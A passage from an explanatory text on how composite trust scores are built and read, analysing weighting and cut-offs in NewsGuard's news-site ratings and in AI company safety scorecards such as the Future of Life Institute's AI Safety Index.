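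A weighted sum hides how a case earned its total. Compare sub-scores of 90, 90 and 0 with sub-scores of 60, 60 and 60:

| Sub-scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 90, 80, 10 | 60 | 41.6 | 10 |
| 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The *geometric mean* of three numbers is the cube root of their product. It lets high scores partly compensate for a low one, but the lower that score falls, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset each further point lost. In the middle row, raising the 10 to 20 lifts the geometric mean from 41.6 to 52.4, while raising the 80 to 90 lifts it only to 43.3. The ordinary mean rises to 63.3 either way. The minimum allows no compensation, so it rises only when the weakest score does.

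The OECD handbook treats the weights in a sum as rates of exchange, not measures of importance. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and transparency 0.25, a site can offset each point it loses on accuracy by gaining two on transparency. Makers who would not accept that trade should not use a plain sum. They can use a geometric mean, or add a *veto rule*, under which a site that fails on one essential component gets a bad label whatever its total. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli also hope their findings will encourage developers to try non-compensatory methods.

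With both alternatives, one rater's mistaken judgement can ruin the whole score. A geometric mean is zero if any of its inputs is zero, and a veto rule has the same weakness.

### Redrawing the weights

If no set of weights is clearly right, the makers can test how much the ranks depend on the choice. They have a program draw thousands of random sets of weights, recompute every score with each set, and record how each case's rank changes. The more a case's rank varies across the draws, the more it depends on the makers' choice of weights rather than on its sub-scores.

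Take four sites rated on three components:

- Site A has 95, 92 and 93.
- Site B has 90, 90 and 0.
- Site C has 60, 60 and 60.
- Site D has 20, 30 and 0.

Site A comes first and site D last under any weights, because A has the best value on every component and no site does worse than D on any. Sites B and C tie under equal weights. B moves ahead whenever the third component has a weight below one-third, which happens in 56% of draws if the program draws evenly from all sets of positive weights that add up to 1. A publisher could state the first and last places with confidence and should report B and C as tied.

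The same method works for the other choices made in building the score. If a geometric mean replaces the sum, B falls to zero and ties with D, whatever the weights. *Ratings and Rankings* cites earlier work by some of its authors that varies all these choices together and traces how the uncertainty affects the final index.

### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard is a good test case because it publishes its whole formula. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated on 14 April 2026, lists nine criteria, each worth a fixed number of points.

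| Criterion, in short | Group | Points |
|---|---|---|
| No significant false or egregiously misleading content | Credibility | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | Credibility | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | Credibility | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | Credibility | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | Credibility | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | Transparency | 7.5 |
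| Labels advertising clearly | Transparency | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | Transparency | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact details or biographies | Transparency | 5 |

An analyst with training in journalism investigates the site and decides whether it passes each criterion. If the site seems likely to fail one, the analyst contacts the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and NewsGuard's co-chief executives then review the result, and the company publishes it with a written explanation called a Nutrition Label.

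A site gets all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard concedes that this can make scores less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. It also concedes that the criterion on naming authors has a weakness, because an otherwise excellent outlet that withholds its reporters' names for their safety gets 95 instead of 100.

The total determines the label. A score of 100 means "High Credibility", 75 to 99 "Generally Credible", 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions", 40 to 59 "Proceed with Caution", and below 40 "Proceed with Maximum Caution". NewsGuard describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable.

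The next table applies the formula to some invented sites. The last column gives the score each site would have if all nine criteria had equal weight.

| What the site fails | NewsGuard score | Label | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content only | 78 | Generally Credible | 89 |
| All four transparency criteria | 75 | Generally Credible | 56 |
| False content and responsible reporting | 60 | Credible with Exceptions | 78 |
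| Corrections, opinion, ownership, advertising | 60 | Credible with Exceptions | 56 |
| False content, responsible reporting, author names | 55 | Proceed with Caution | 67 |
| False content, responsible reporting, headlines | 50 | Proceed with Caution | 67 |

NewsGuard's weights are better than equal weights, which would give the four transparency criteria 44% of the total instead of 25% and would rate a truthful but secretive site far below a transparent one that publishes significant falsehoods.

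Even so, a site can fail the two heaviest criteria and avoid being rated unreliable. Such a site publishes false content at a level that, in NewsGuard's judgement, puts readers at risk of being seriously misled, and it does not report responsibly. But it scores exactly 60 points because it corrects its errors, labels its opinion pieces and advertisements, writes fair headlines and names its owner, editors and authors. If it stopped naming its authors, it would lose 5 points and be rated unreliable. The label would change because of the least important criterion, although the false content, which matters most to a reader, had not changed.

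That site has the same score as one that gets its facts right but never prints a correction, mixes news with opinion, hides its owner and disguises its advertising. If a program drew the weights for all nine criteria at random, the transparent but inaccurate site would outrank the accurate one in 81% of draws, because it fails only two criteria and the accurate site fails four. If the program stayed close to NewsGuard's own weights, each site would rank higher about half the time. The tie at 60 depends on the exact points NewsGuard assigns, and neither order is robust to changes in the weights.

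### Criteria that overlap or do not apply

The two heaviest criteria are also connected. NewsGuard lists failing the false-content criterion as one reason a site might fail on responsible reporting. Analysts don't have to apply that reason automatically, but when they do apply it, a site with no other failures loses 40 points instead of 22 and scores 60 instead of 78.

This may be deliberate, since someone who publishes serious falsehoods has probably also gathered information badly. But the penalty for false content is then larger than the stated weight of 22. A reader who treats the two failures as separate findings would also count the same evidence twice.

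When a criterion doesn't apply to a site, NewsGuard marks it "N/A" and awards full points. A site without advertisements gets the 7.5 points for labelling them, and one without headlines gets the 10 points for headlines. An advocacy group's website that is open about its mission can get the 12.5 points for separating news from opinion. The rule is reasonable in that a site can't disguise advertisements it doesn't have.

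Full credit for criteria that don't apply does raise scores, though. If the site that fails the two heaviest criteria carries no advertising, it has earned 52.5 of the 92.5 points that apply to it, or 57%. Full credit for the advertising criterion raises its score to 60, which is enough to pass. If all three exemptions applied, the site would have earned 30 of 70 points, or 43%, and would still score 60.

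### Effective weights in one American state

For a pass-fail criterion, the spread depends only on the points and on the share p of sites that pass:

spread = points × √(p × (1 − p))

The spread of a pass-or-fail criterion, meaning the standard deviation of the points it awards, is largest when half the sites pass and zero when all of them do. NewsGuard's *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report*, funded by The Lenfest Institute, gives pass rates for publications in or covering the state. Of these sites, 99.38% pass the 22-point criterion on false content, and about 70% pass the 18-point criterion on responsible reporting. The spreads are therefore 1.7 and 8.2 points. Ignoring any overlap between the two, responsible reporting contributes about 23 times as much to the variance of the scores as false content does.

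So the criterion with the highest stated weight has almost no effective weight in the Pennsylvania sample, less than a 5-point criterion that half the sites failed would have. It is meant to catch publishers of serious falsehoods wherever they appear, and they are rare in that sample, so its low effective weight is not a defect in the formula. But someone who uses the scores to compare two Pennsylvania newspapers will nearly always be comparing their sourcing, corrections and disclosures. In a sample with many hoax sites, the same formula would mostly separate sites that publish serious falsehoods from sites that don't.

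NewsGuard's nine criteria overlap heavily across its whole database. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) ran a factor analysis of the criteria in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*. According to a summary of the paper on the website of the media researcher Fabio Giglietto, one dominant factor accounted for 58.1% of the variance. It consisted mainly of two criteria, false content and deceptive headlines, which had a correlation of .9.

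Sites that fail on false content therefore usually fail on headlines too, and if they also fail on responsible reporting, they score 50 or lower. The site with exactly 60 points is possible under the rules but probably uncommon. Because of this overlap, up to half of the 100 points can depend on much the same judgement about a site. Dawes's argument also applies here. Because the criteria tend to rise and fall together, moderately different weights would rank most of the database in much the same way.

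### The same points for a different criterion

The formula can stay the same while the meaning of its parts changes. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), which describes a collection of news articles with ratings of their sources, gives the 22-point criterion as "Does not repeatedly publish false content". The criterion now reads "Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level". *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues, 2024) still gives the older wording, with the same points.

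The old wording makes repetition the test, while the current one depends on how badly a visitor risks being misled on important topics and covers misleading as well as false content. A site that often publishes small falsehoods about celebrities might therefore have gone from failing to passing, and one that makes only literally true statements but leaves out the overwhelming evidence against its claims might now fail after passing before. The number of sites whose result changed depends on how analysts applied the old wording, and their practice may have been closer to the new wording than the text suggests. The old phrase still appears in the current document's list of reasons for failing on responsible reporting.

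A 22-point difference between a site's 2024 score and its late-2026 score could come from a change in the site or in the criterion, and a reader can't tell which from the scores alone.

Another criterion uses a measurable practice, publishing corrections, as a proxy for reliability. To pass, a site generally has to publish at least one correction a year. A large newspaper that makes many mistakes and corrects some can pass, while a small, careful site that has found nothing to correct can lose 12.5 points, unless it is less than a year old. NewsGuard presumably reasons that every outlet makes mistakes, which is true of outlets that publish a lot.

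### Stable scores and an unstable line

Many researchers measure how much misinformation people share online by looking up the NewsGuard score of the website behind each link, because nobody can check millions of articles one by one. Lühring and colleagues tested whether the ratings are steady enough for this and found that ratings and coverage had been relatively stable since 2022, especially for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. The team's conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), report that a site's score changes every two years on average.

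The average score nevertheless fell as the database grew. According to Giglietto's summary, it dropped from 71.8 to 63.6 while the number of sources rose from 2,375 to 12,288, mainly because NewsGuard added less trustworthy sites rather than marking down existing ones. If none of the original scores had changed, the added sites would have averaged about 62. An analyst who plotted the yearly average could mistake this change in the mix of sources for a decline in the quality of news.

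Stability is evidence of reliability only. The slides name the main drawback of the database themselves: "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it".

The cut-off at 60 is the greater danger. To test its effect, Lühring and colleagues repeated *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022), a study by Lasser and colleagues of politicians' Twitter posts in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. The study counted a link as untrustworthy if its website scored below 60. Lasser and colleagues had good reason to trust these labels. They had also compiled a list from other fact-checkers, and for the 1,677 sites that appeared in both sources, the two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

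Lühring and colleagues reran the analysis with six versions of the database from different dates, and also with scores matched to the month of each post. The average scores of the politicians' links were stable throughout, but the shares of untrustworthy links varied. According to the summary, the share for Republicans was 2–3% with some versions and 8% with another. The share for the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a German far-right party, roughly doubled with the 2024 version, almost entirely because the score of one tabloid's website, bild.de, had fallen below 60.

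In an invented example, a party's politicians share 1,000 links, of which 20 lead to very bad sites and 100 to a tabloid with a score of 62. NewsGuard then finds that the tabloid no longer names its authors and lowers its score to 57. For the same links, the party's average score falls by half a point, while its share of untrustworthy links rises from 2% to 12%.

*Media culling*, an attack on NewsGuard by Multipolar, a German magazine the company was reviewing, gives bild.de's score in April 2022 as 69.5. Under NewsGuard's weights, a site can get that score only by failing the responsible reporting criterion and losing another 12.5 points elsewhere. If Bild also failed the headlines criterion, its score would fall to 59.5, just below the cut-off of 60.

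Lühring and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use the scores themselves rather than a two-way label. If a label is unavoidable, researchers should match the version of the database to the date of each post. Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues used the scores in *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022), so one site crossing a cut-off can have little effect on their result. They report that when Republican members of Congress used 10% more language about personal belief, the sources they linked to scored 12.8 points lower.

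### Where other researchers draw the line

Evidence supports 60 as a cut-off, at least for clear cases. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022) checked NewsGuard's labels against two outside lists. NewsGuard rated 88% of the sites on a list of fake-news publishers as unreliable, and 99% of the sites on a list of mainstream outlets as reliable. These sites are the easiest to tell apart. More than 41% of the roughly 5,000 sites NewsGuard had rated at the time scored below 60. That group is much larger than the set of fake-news publishers, and the two lists don't cover most of it.

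Researchers also apply the 60-point cut-off differently. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (2026) treats scores *above* 60 as trustworthy, whereas NewsGuard's own band starts *at* 60. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) counts sites above 60 as mainstream and sites at 30 or lower as low-credibility. A site that fails only the two heaviest criteria scores 60, so it is credible to NewsGuard, not trustworthy in the paper on information voids, and in neither group in the Bluesky analysis.

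Lin and colleagues combined ratings from six sources into scores from 0 to 1. These scores have no official cut-off, so each team sets its own. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) divides the scale into thirds, with "unreliable" below 0.33 and "reliable" above 0.66. Its sites, which came from the messaging service Telegram, had a median score of 0.63, so most fell short of "reliable". Most would have passed if the upper cut-off had been 0.60.

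*Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) derives its cut-off from 1,420 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for factual accuracy. The cut-off is 0.647, the value that best separated the highly factual sites from the rest as measured by *Youden's J*, which is the share of trustworthy sites correctly accepted minus the share of questionable sites wrongly accepted. A site scoring 0.65 would count as trustworthy under this cut-off but as "questionable" under the division into thirds.

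Fitting a cut-off to labels is better than dividing a scale by eye, but this case has two weaknesses. Media Bias/Fact Check is one of the six sources in the combined score, so the score is partly predicting one of its own inputs. Youden's J also doesn't account for the base rate, so if questionable sites are rare in a new collection, most sites below the cut-off could still be reliable.

A simple precaution is to avoid a label that claims more than the score supports. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which also relies on NewsGuard's ratings, uses "low-NG" and "high-NG" for content and reserves "misinformation" for the wider phenomenon. The paper notes that the scores describe sources, not the accuracy of individual articles.

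### The charge of political bias

Conservative politicians in the United States accuse NewsGuard of favouring the left. According to Giglietto's summary, right-leaning sites average 26.4 points and left-leaning sites 60.6. These averages cover only the sources with a political label, which are about a third of the total and mostly American.

Lühring and colleagues think it unlikely that NewsGuard is biased against the right, either by picking bad right-wing sites and overlooking bad left-wing ones or by marking right-wing sites too harshly. NewsGuard chooses most sites by their web traffic, and a manual check in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany found that almost no news site with substantial traffic was missing. The few gaps did not favour either side. Lühring and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the right to the many small partisan sites on the American right that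 lack editorial standards and disclosures.

The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where Lühring works, announced these results in *NewsGuard* (2025), with the headline finding that the study showed no bias against conservative outlets. The headline accurately reports the team's finding, but the evidence on selection is much stronger than the evidence on marking. If right-leaning sites have worse practices, both a fair rater and a biased one will give them lower scores. Telling the two apart would require comparing the scores of left- and right-leaning sites with the same independently established record of false stories.

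The hub's announcement also cites NewsGuard's agreement with other raters, but the raters could share a bias. It also cites research that found misinformation circulates mostly on the right. Some of that research, including the study of politicians' links, uses source ratings to measure misinformation, so it can't independently support those ratings.

Critics cite individual ratings. The magazine Multipolar, for example, objects that NewsGuard gave 95 points to tagesschau.de, the website of Germany's main public television news, and that the journalist who wrote the rating also freelances for public television. Multipolar has an interest in discrediting NewsGuard, but its complaint is still relevant because one analyst drafts the nine pass-or-fail judgements. Editors do review each draft, and NewsGuard publishes their names.

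A more serious case concerns the origin of Covid-19. The Daily Economy's *Who Fact Checks the Fact Checkers?*, from the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, criticises NewsGuard for penalising sites that discussed the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory. NewsGuard later reassessed its ratings of some 225 sites, conceding that the theory was unsubstantiated but not provably false. This was a shared error because the same mistaken premise affected every site that had discussed the theory. If an analyst had failed a site on false content for that reason alone, the site would have lost 22 points, or 40 in total if the analyst had also applied the listed reason for failing it on responsible reporting.

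## Company safety scorecards: averaging expert grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). NewsGuard's points are fixed and public, but the index lets its reviewers set most of the weights. No company scored above a C+ in this edition, the fourth since 2024.

### From evidence to a grade

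The institute's staff choose companies mainly by how capable their models are and whether the companies keep investing in new ones. They also include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They then collect evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws |
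| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, past incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The company's published policy for managing severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation |

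The summer edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Staff sort the evidence into grading sheets that show each company's record on each indicator.

Seven reviewers, mostly computer science professors and AI governance specialists, read the sheets and give each company one letter grade in each domain that matches their own expertise. A written scale describes what each letter means, but the indicators have no scores of their own, and reviewers decide how much each indicator matters. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

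The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A and 3.7 for an A- down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then takes an equally weighted average of the six domain scores. If four reviewers gave a company B, B-, C+ and C in one domain, its domain score would be (3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 4 = 2.5.

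| Company | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information | Score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
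| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

### What the letters leave out

The overall letter grades are consistent with always rounding down. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+ and appears in the table as a C, although the report's text calls it a C+. xAI's 0.65 is 0.05 short of a D- and is graded F. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B- and is graded C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise all three grades, and with Anthropic at a B-, it would no longer be true that no company scored above a C+.

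The domain letters also seem to be rounded down. Averaging Anthropic's six letters gives 2.55 instead of the published 2.66, and the same calculation gives too low a score for all nine companies. Rounding can lower a score most at the bottom of the scale, where an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

This probably explains why Z.ai has a higher total than Alibaba Cloud, even though the two have the same letter in five domains and Alibaba Cloud has the better one in Governance & Accountability. Z.ai must have scored slightly better in at least one domain where they share a letter. A reader with only the letters would rank Alibaba Cloud higher, although the 0.01 gap between the totals is too small to support any ranking.

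One reviewer can move a company across a grade boundary. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI from a C to a B-, the domain score would rise by 0.7 / 4 = 0.175 and the total by about 0.03, to 2.31, a C+. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a company's C reflects seven similar opinions or a split between B and D.

Averaging seven reviewers' grades also can't remove an error in the material they all read. The grading sheet for HELM Safety lists an average of 0.87 for Google's Gemini, but its results on the five benchmarks are 0.87, 0.93, 0.00, 0.94 and 0.75, which average 0.70. The published average matches that of the four nonzero results.

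The zero comes from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Guessing would earn about a third of the marks, so the scoring most likely failed to read the model's answers. Leaving the zero out may have been sensible, but Mistral's 0.14 on the same test, also well below guessing, stayed in. Without it, Mistral's average would rise from 0.67 to 0.81. The sheet for another benchmark, AIR-Bench, gives Gemini an average of 0.77. Gemini's scores on the four parts are all between 0.81 and 0.85, so no average of them could be that low.

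### Which ranks survive other weights

Each domain has a stated weight of one-sixth, but some separate the companies more than others. The effective weight calculated from the letter grades, meaning a domain's share of the differences between totals, is 20% for Governance & Accountability, 15% for Current Harms and only 11% for Existential Safety. The Future of Life Institute gives existential risk special emphasis, but six of the nine companies got an F in that domain, so it does little to separate them. It mainly lowers the leaders' totals. Without it, Anthropic's score would be about 2.9, a B-.

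The next table recalculates the totals from the letters under other weights. Because the letters hide decimals, only the larger differences mean much.

| Company | Equal weights | Without Current Harms | Current Harms counts for half | Without Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.61 | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.06 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.80 |
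| Meta | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The gap between the top three companies and the rest is the most secure result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than any of the other six companies in every domain, so no choice of domain weights can push one of them below third place. Anthropic's lead is also robust. The institute says OpenAI has the better unrounded score in Risk Assessment, but OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if that domain had more than half of the total weight.

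Places four to eight are much less certain. Meta stays fourth only if Current Harms makes up less than about 39% of the overall score, because Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai score much higher in that domain. If the domain were removed, xAI would rise from seventh to fifth.

This exercise covers only the weights between domains. The reviewers' weights within a domain also matter, but they are unpublished, so nobody outside the institute can vary them the way a program can vary NewsGuard's points. In the summary of Current Harms, for example, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although the institute says six of the nine companies pursue it.

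### Composites inside the composite

Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are themselves composite scores:

- HELM Safety averages five benchmarks.
- AIR-Bench averages 5,694 tests across 314 categories of risk.
- TrustLLM combines six dimensions, such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy, from more than 30 datasets.
- The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, averages six benchmarks on a scale where lower is better.

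A single chatbot answer can therefore be combined with others four times, into a benchmark score, a suite score, a domain score and an overall grade. Stewart and colleagues' audit of HELM Safety found that even one of its benchmarks mixes several abilities, and each later average mixes in more.

Nesting also reduces the influence of any one test. MASK, the test of lying under pressure, is one of six benchmarks in the Center for AI Safety's average. If reviewers gave the nine indicators equal weight, MASK would account for about 0.3% of a company's overall score (1/6 × 1/9 × 1/6). With the same equal weighting, a company's whistleblowing policy and its record of following it would account for 12.5%, because three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing.

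Missing test results also affect the scores built from them. Alibaba Cloud has no result on a test of how well AI agents resist attacks, so its average from the Center for AI Safety covers five benchmarks while other companies' averages cover six. Meta's newest model, Muse Spark, has no results on any of the four composites. Meta's D- in Current Harms rests on other evidence, such as the $375 million in penalties it faces after a jury found it liable for misleading consumers about children's safety.

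The reviewers' grades clearly reflected more than benchmark results. xAI had the third-best average on the Center for AI Safety's suite, and its HELM Safety score equalled the figure printed for Google's Gemini. But it got an F, mainly because of reports that its chatbot Grok had mass-produced sexualised images, including images of minors. A fixed formula without a veto rule would have let decent benchmark results offset the scandal. The reviewers' discretion prevented that, but no written rule guarantees that they would treat another company the same way.

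### What "safety" means in the total

A company's overall grade combines its models' behavior, its disclosures, and its positions on public policy. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, and that the index is better for comparing companies' governance than for ranking products.

The mixture is clearest under Information Sharing. Companies get credit for publishing their models' system prompts, the standing instructions that shape every conversation. Other indicators track who answered the institute's own survey and who endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. Someone who thinks such a ban would be a mistake has no reason to count a refusal to sign as evidence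 of unsafe conduct.

The same act can also count for a company on one indicator and against it on another. When a company releases its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run the model privately, which counts in the company's favour on the privacy indicator. Anyone can also strip out the model's safeguards, which counts against the company on the indicator for fine-tuning (further training). Both indicators belong to Current Harms, so the reviewer decides which matters more. Mistral, which releases its weights, told Axios that the index penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It argued that customers can add controls suited to their needs, and that independent scrutiny of open models checks the power of a few companies.

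Even the grading scales combine different things. An A in Risk Assessment requires both excellent, independently reviewed testing and "no serious harm potential". A company that met the first condition and found a dangerous capability would fail the second.

Reviewers see mostly what companies choose to publish, which makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor safety work, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. For instance, it can't grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely reveal this. The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

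Openness can therefore bring criticism as well as credit. OpenAI disclosed in the survey that outsiders finished testing its GPT-5.5 model only after broad use inside the company, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess such risks earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify when their outside tests happened, so reviewers could not criticise them for the timing. OpenAI still came first in Risk Assessment, which suggests that its detailed answers helped its grade overall.

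The reviewers disagreed about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral because they had little information. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation. An F for governance at one of these companies mostly means that nobody outside knows what happens there.

### Reading the trend arrows

The summer table has an arrow beside each company whose letter grade has changed since the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. OpenAI got a downward arrow when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud had larger drops, from 2.08 to 2.01 and from 0.98 to 0.87, but got no arrow because their letters stayed the same.

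Larger changes are also hard to interpret, because the index changed between editions. Two of the eight earlier reviewers left and a new one joined. Current Harms gained two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. xAI did not answer the survey this time, which removed a source of evidence and counted against it on the indicator for survey participation.

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in the summer edition. In Risk Assessment, where the six indicators stayed the same, six of the eight received a lower letter grade. Worse practices could explain this pattern, but so could stricter reviewers or higher expectations of more powerful models. The reviewers' comments suggest that at least some of the decline is real, since they describe specific commitments to pause development that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened. Comparing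 the two totals can't show how much of the drop comes from worse practices.

The institute already has the data to answer the question. It could recalculate the grades in both editions using only the six reviewers who served on both panels, and publish the change for the domains whose indicators stayed the same. That would remove the effect of new reviewers, but not the effect of a returning reviewer becoming stricter.

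### Two scorecards with written rules

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, grades a narrower subject: companies' safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scores each one on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from established risk-management principles in other fields. The criteria cover four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

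Written weights make the judgement easier to dispute, because a critic can name the criterion that seems to count too much or too little. The score's meaning is also clearer because it covers only what a company has committed to in writing. It cannot show whether the company keeps those commitments.

The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's four dimensions as the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain and takes much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, but its own panel assigns the grades. Both sets of ratings are therefore based on the same idea of what a good framework contains, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is accurate.

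Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) helped create the second scorecard, which measures only transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data or reports its energy use. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14, and the average was about 41.

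Anyone can look up which points a company missed, and no reviewer applies private weights. But because all indicators count equally, topics that the researchers split into more indicators have more influence on the score. For example, twelve indicators concern how companies acquire data and only three concern how they process it.

Two scorecards that both appear to measure openness can rate the same companies differently. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a C for Information Sharing, the same grade as Google DeepMind. That month, xAI tied for last on the transparency index, while Google finished in the middle. xAI publishes its system prompts, which is one of the ten indicators in the institute's Information Sharing domain, but the transparency index includes many more questions about data, computing power and the effects of models after release.

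The transparency index is also hard to compare across years. Its average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and added new ones. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%, so the Stanford team gathered the evidence on six companies itself. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and concluded that effort strongly affects the result.

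Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Year-to-year comparisons on a single unchanged question are stronger evidence of a trend than the average, and readers can make them because the researchers score each indicator separately.

### Why the institute publishes a grade

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges limitations beyond those of public evidence. One reviewer called Current Harms "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute advises treating good benchmark results as a minimum. It finds some things hard to measure or compare, including psychological harm to users, concentration of power and environmental harm. It also accepts that a focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting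 experts choose weights conflicts with keeping grades consistent.

Its panel also shares a general outlook. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers are prominent in warning about it. They may be right about the risk, and people who worry about severe risks are often the ones who study them. But a shared outlook can lead reviewers to make the same errors, and averaging their grades would not remove those errors.

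The institute argues for public grades because companies' commitments are scattered across many documents, and few people can read them all. A common format lets specialists and the public compare companies and follow them over time, and it provides an outside check on companies that would otherwise assess themselves. The panel's discretion also helps, because graders can respond at once to a scandal that no indicator anticipated.

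Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index already influences discussions inside companies. As evidence that companies care, he said that more than half of them answered the latest survey, whereas there had been little interest at first. Five of nine companies answered in 2026, compared with five of eight for the previous edition, so participation has grown since the early editions but not in the latest one.

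## Percentile ranks and percentages, and how readers take them

The AI Safety Index gives letter grades, which American readers know from school. Most other composite trust scores appear as a number between 0 and 100, often with a percent sign. At least four different calculations produce such numbers, and the display rarely shows which one was used.

### Four numbers for one article

The ten-detector checker gave the water-bill article values that add up to 4.9 out of a possible 10. Its makers could publish any of these numbers about that one result:

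| Number | What it is | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of points | Points as a share of the maximum | 4.9 of 10 points | 49% |
| Percentile rank | Share of the reference group that scores lower | 820 of 1,000 stored articles | 82nd percentile |
| Probability | Share of articles with similar scores that are manipulative | 12 of 120 articles | 10% |
| Share of cases | Share of the items in a list that have some feature | 6 of 10 detectors returned 0.5 or more | 60% |

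Calculating the 49% requires only the article and the formula. The makers also need a stored collection of articles to calculate the percentile rank, and experts to label that collection to calculate the probability. In this example, 120 of the stored articles scored between 45 and 54, and the experts judged 12 of those, or 10%, to be manipulative. The share of cases depends on what is being counted. If the checker flagged six of the article's 40 sentences, the share would be 15%.

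All these numbers are correct, but only the 10% is an estimate of the chance that the article is manipulative. A hurried reader could mistake any of the others for that chance.

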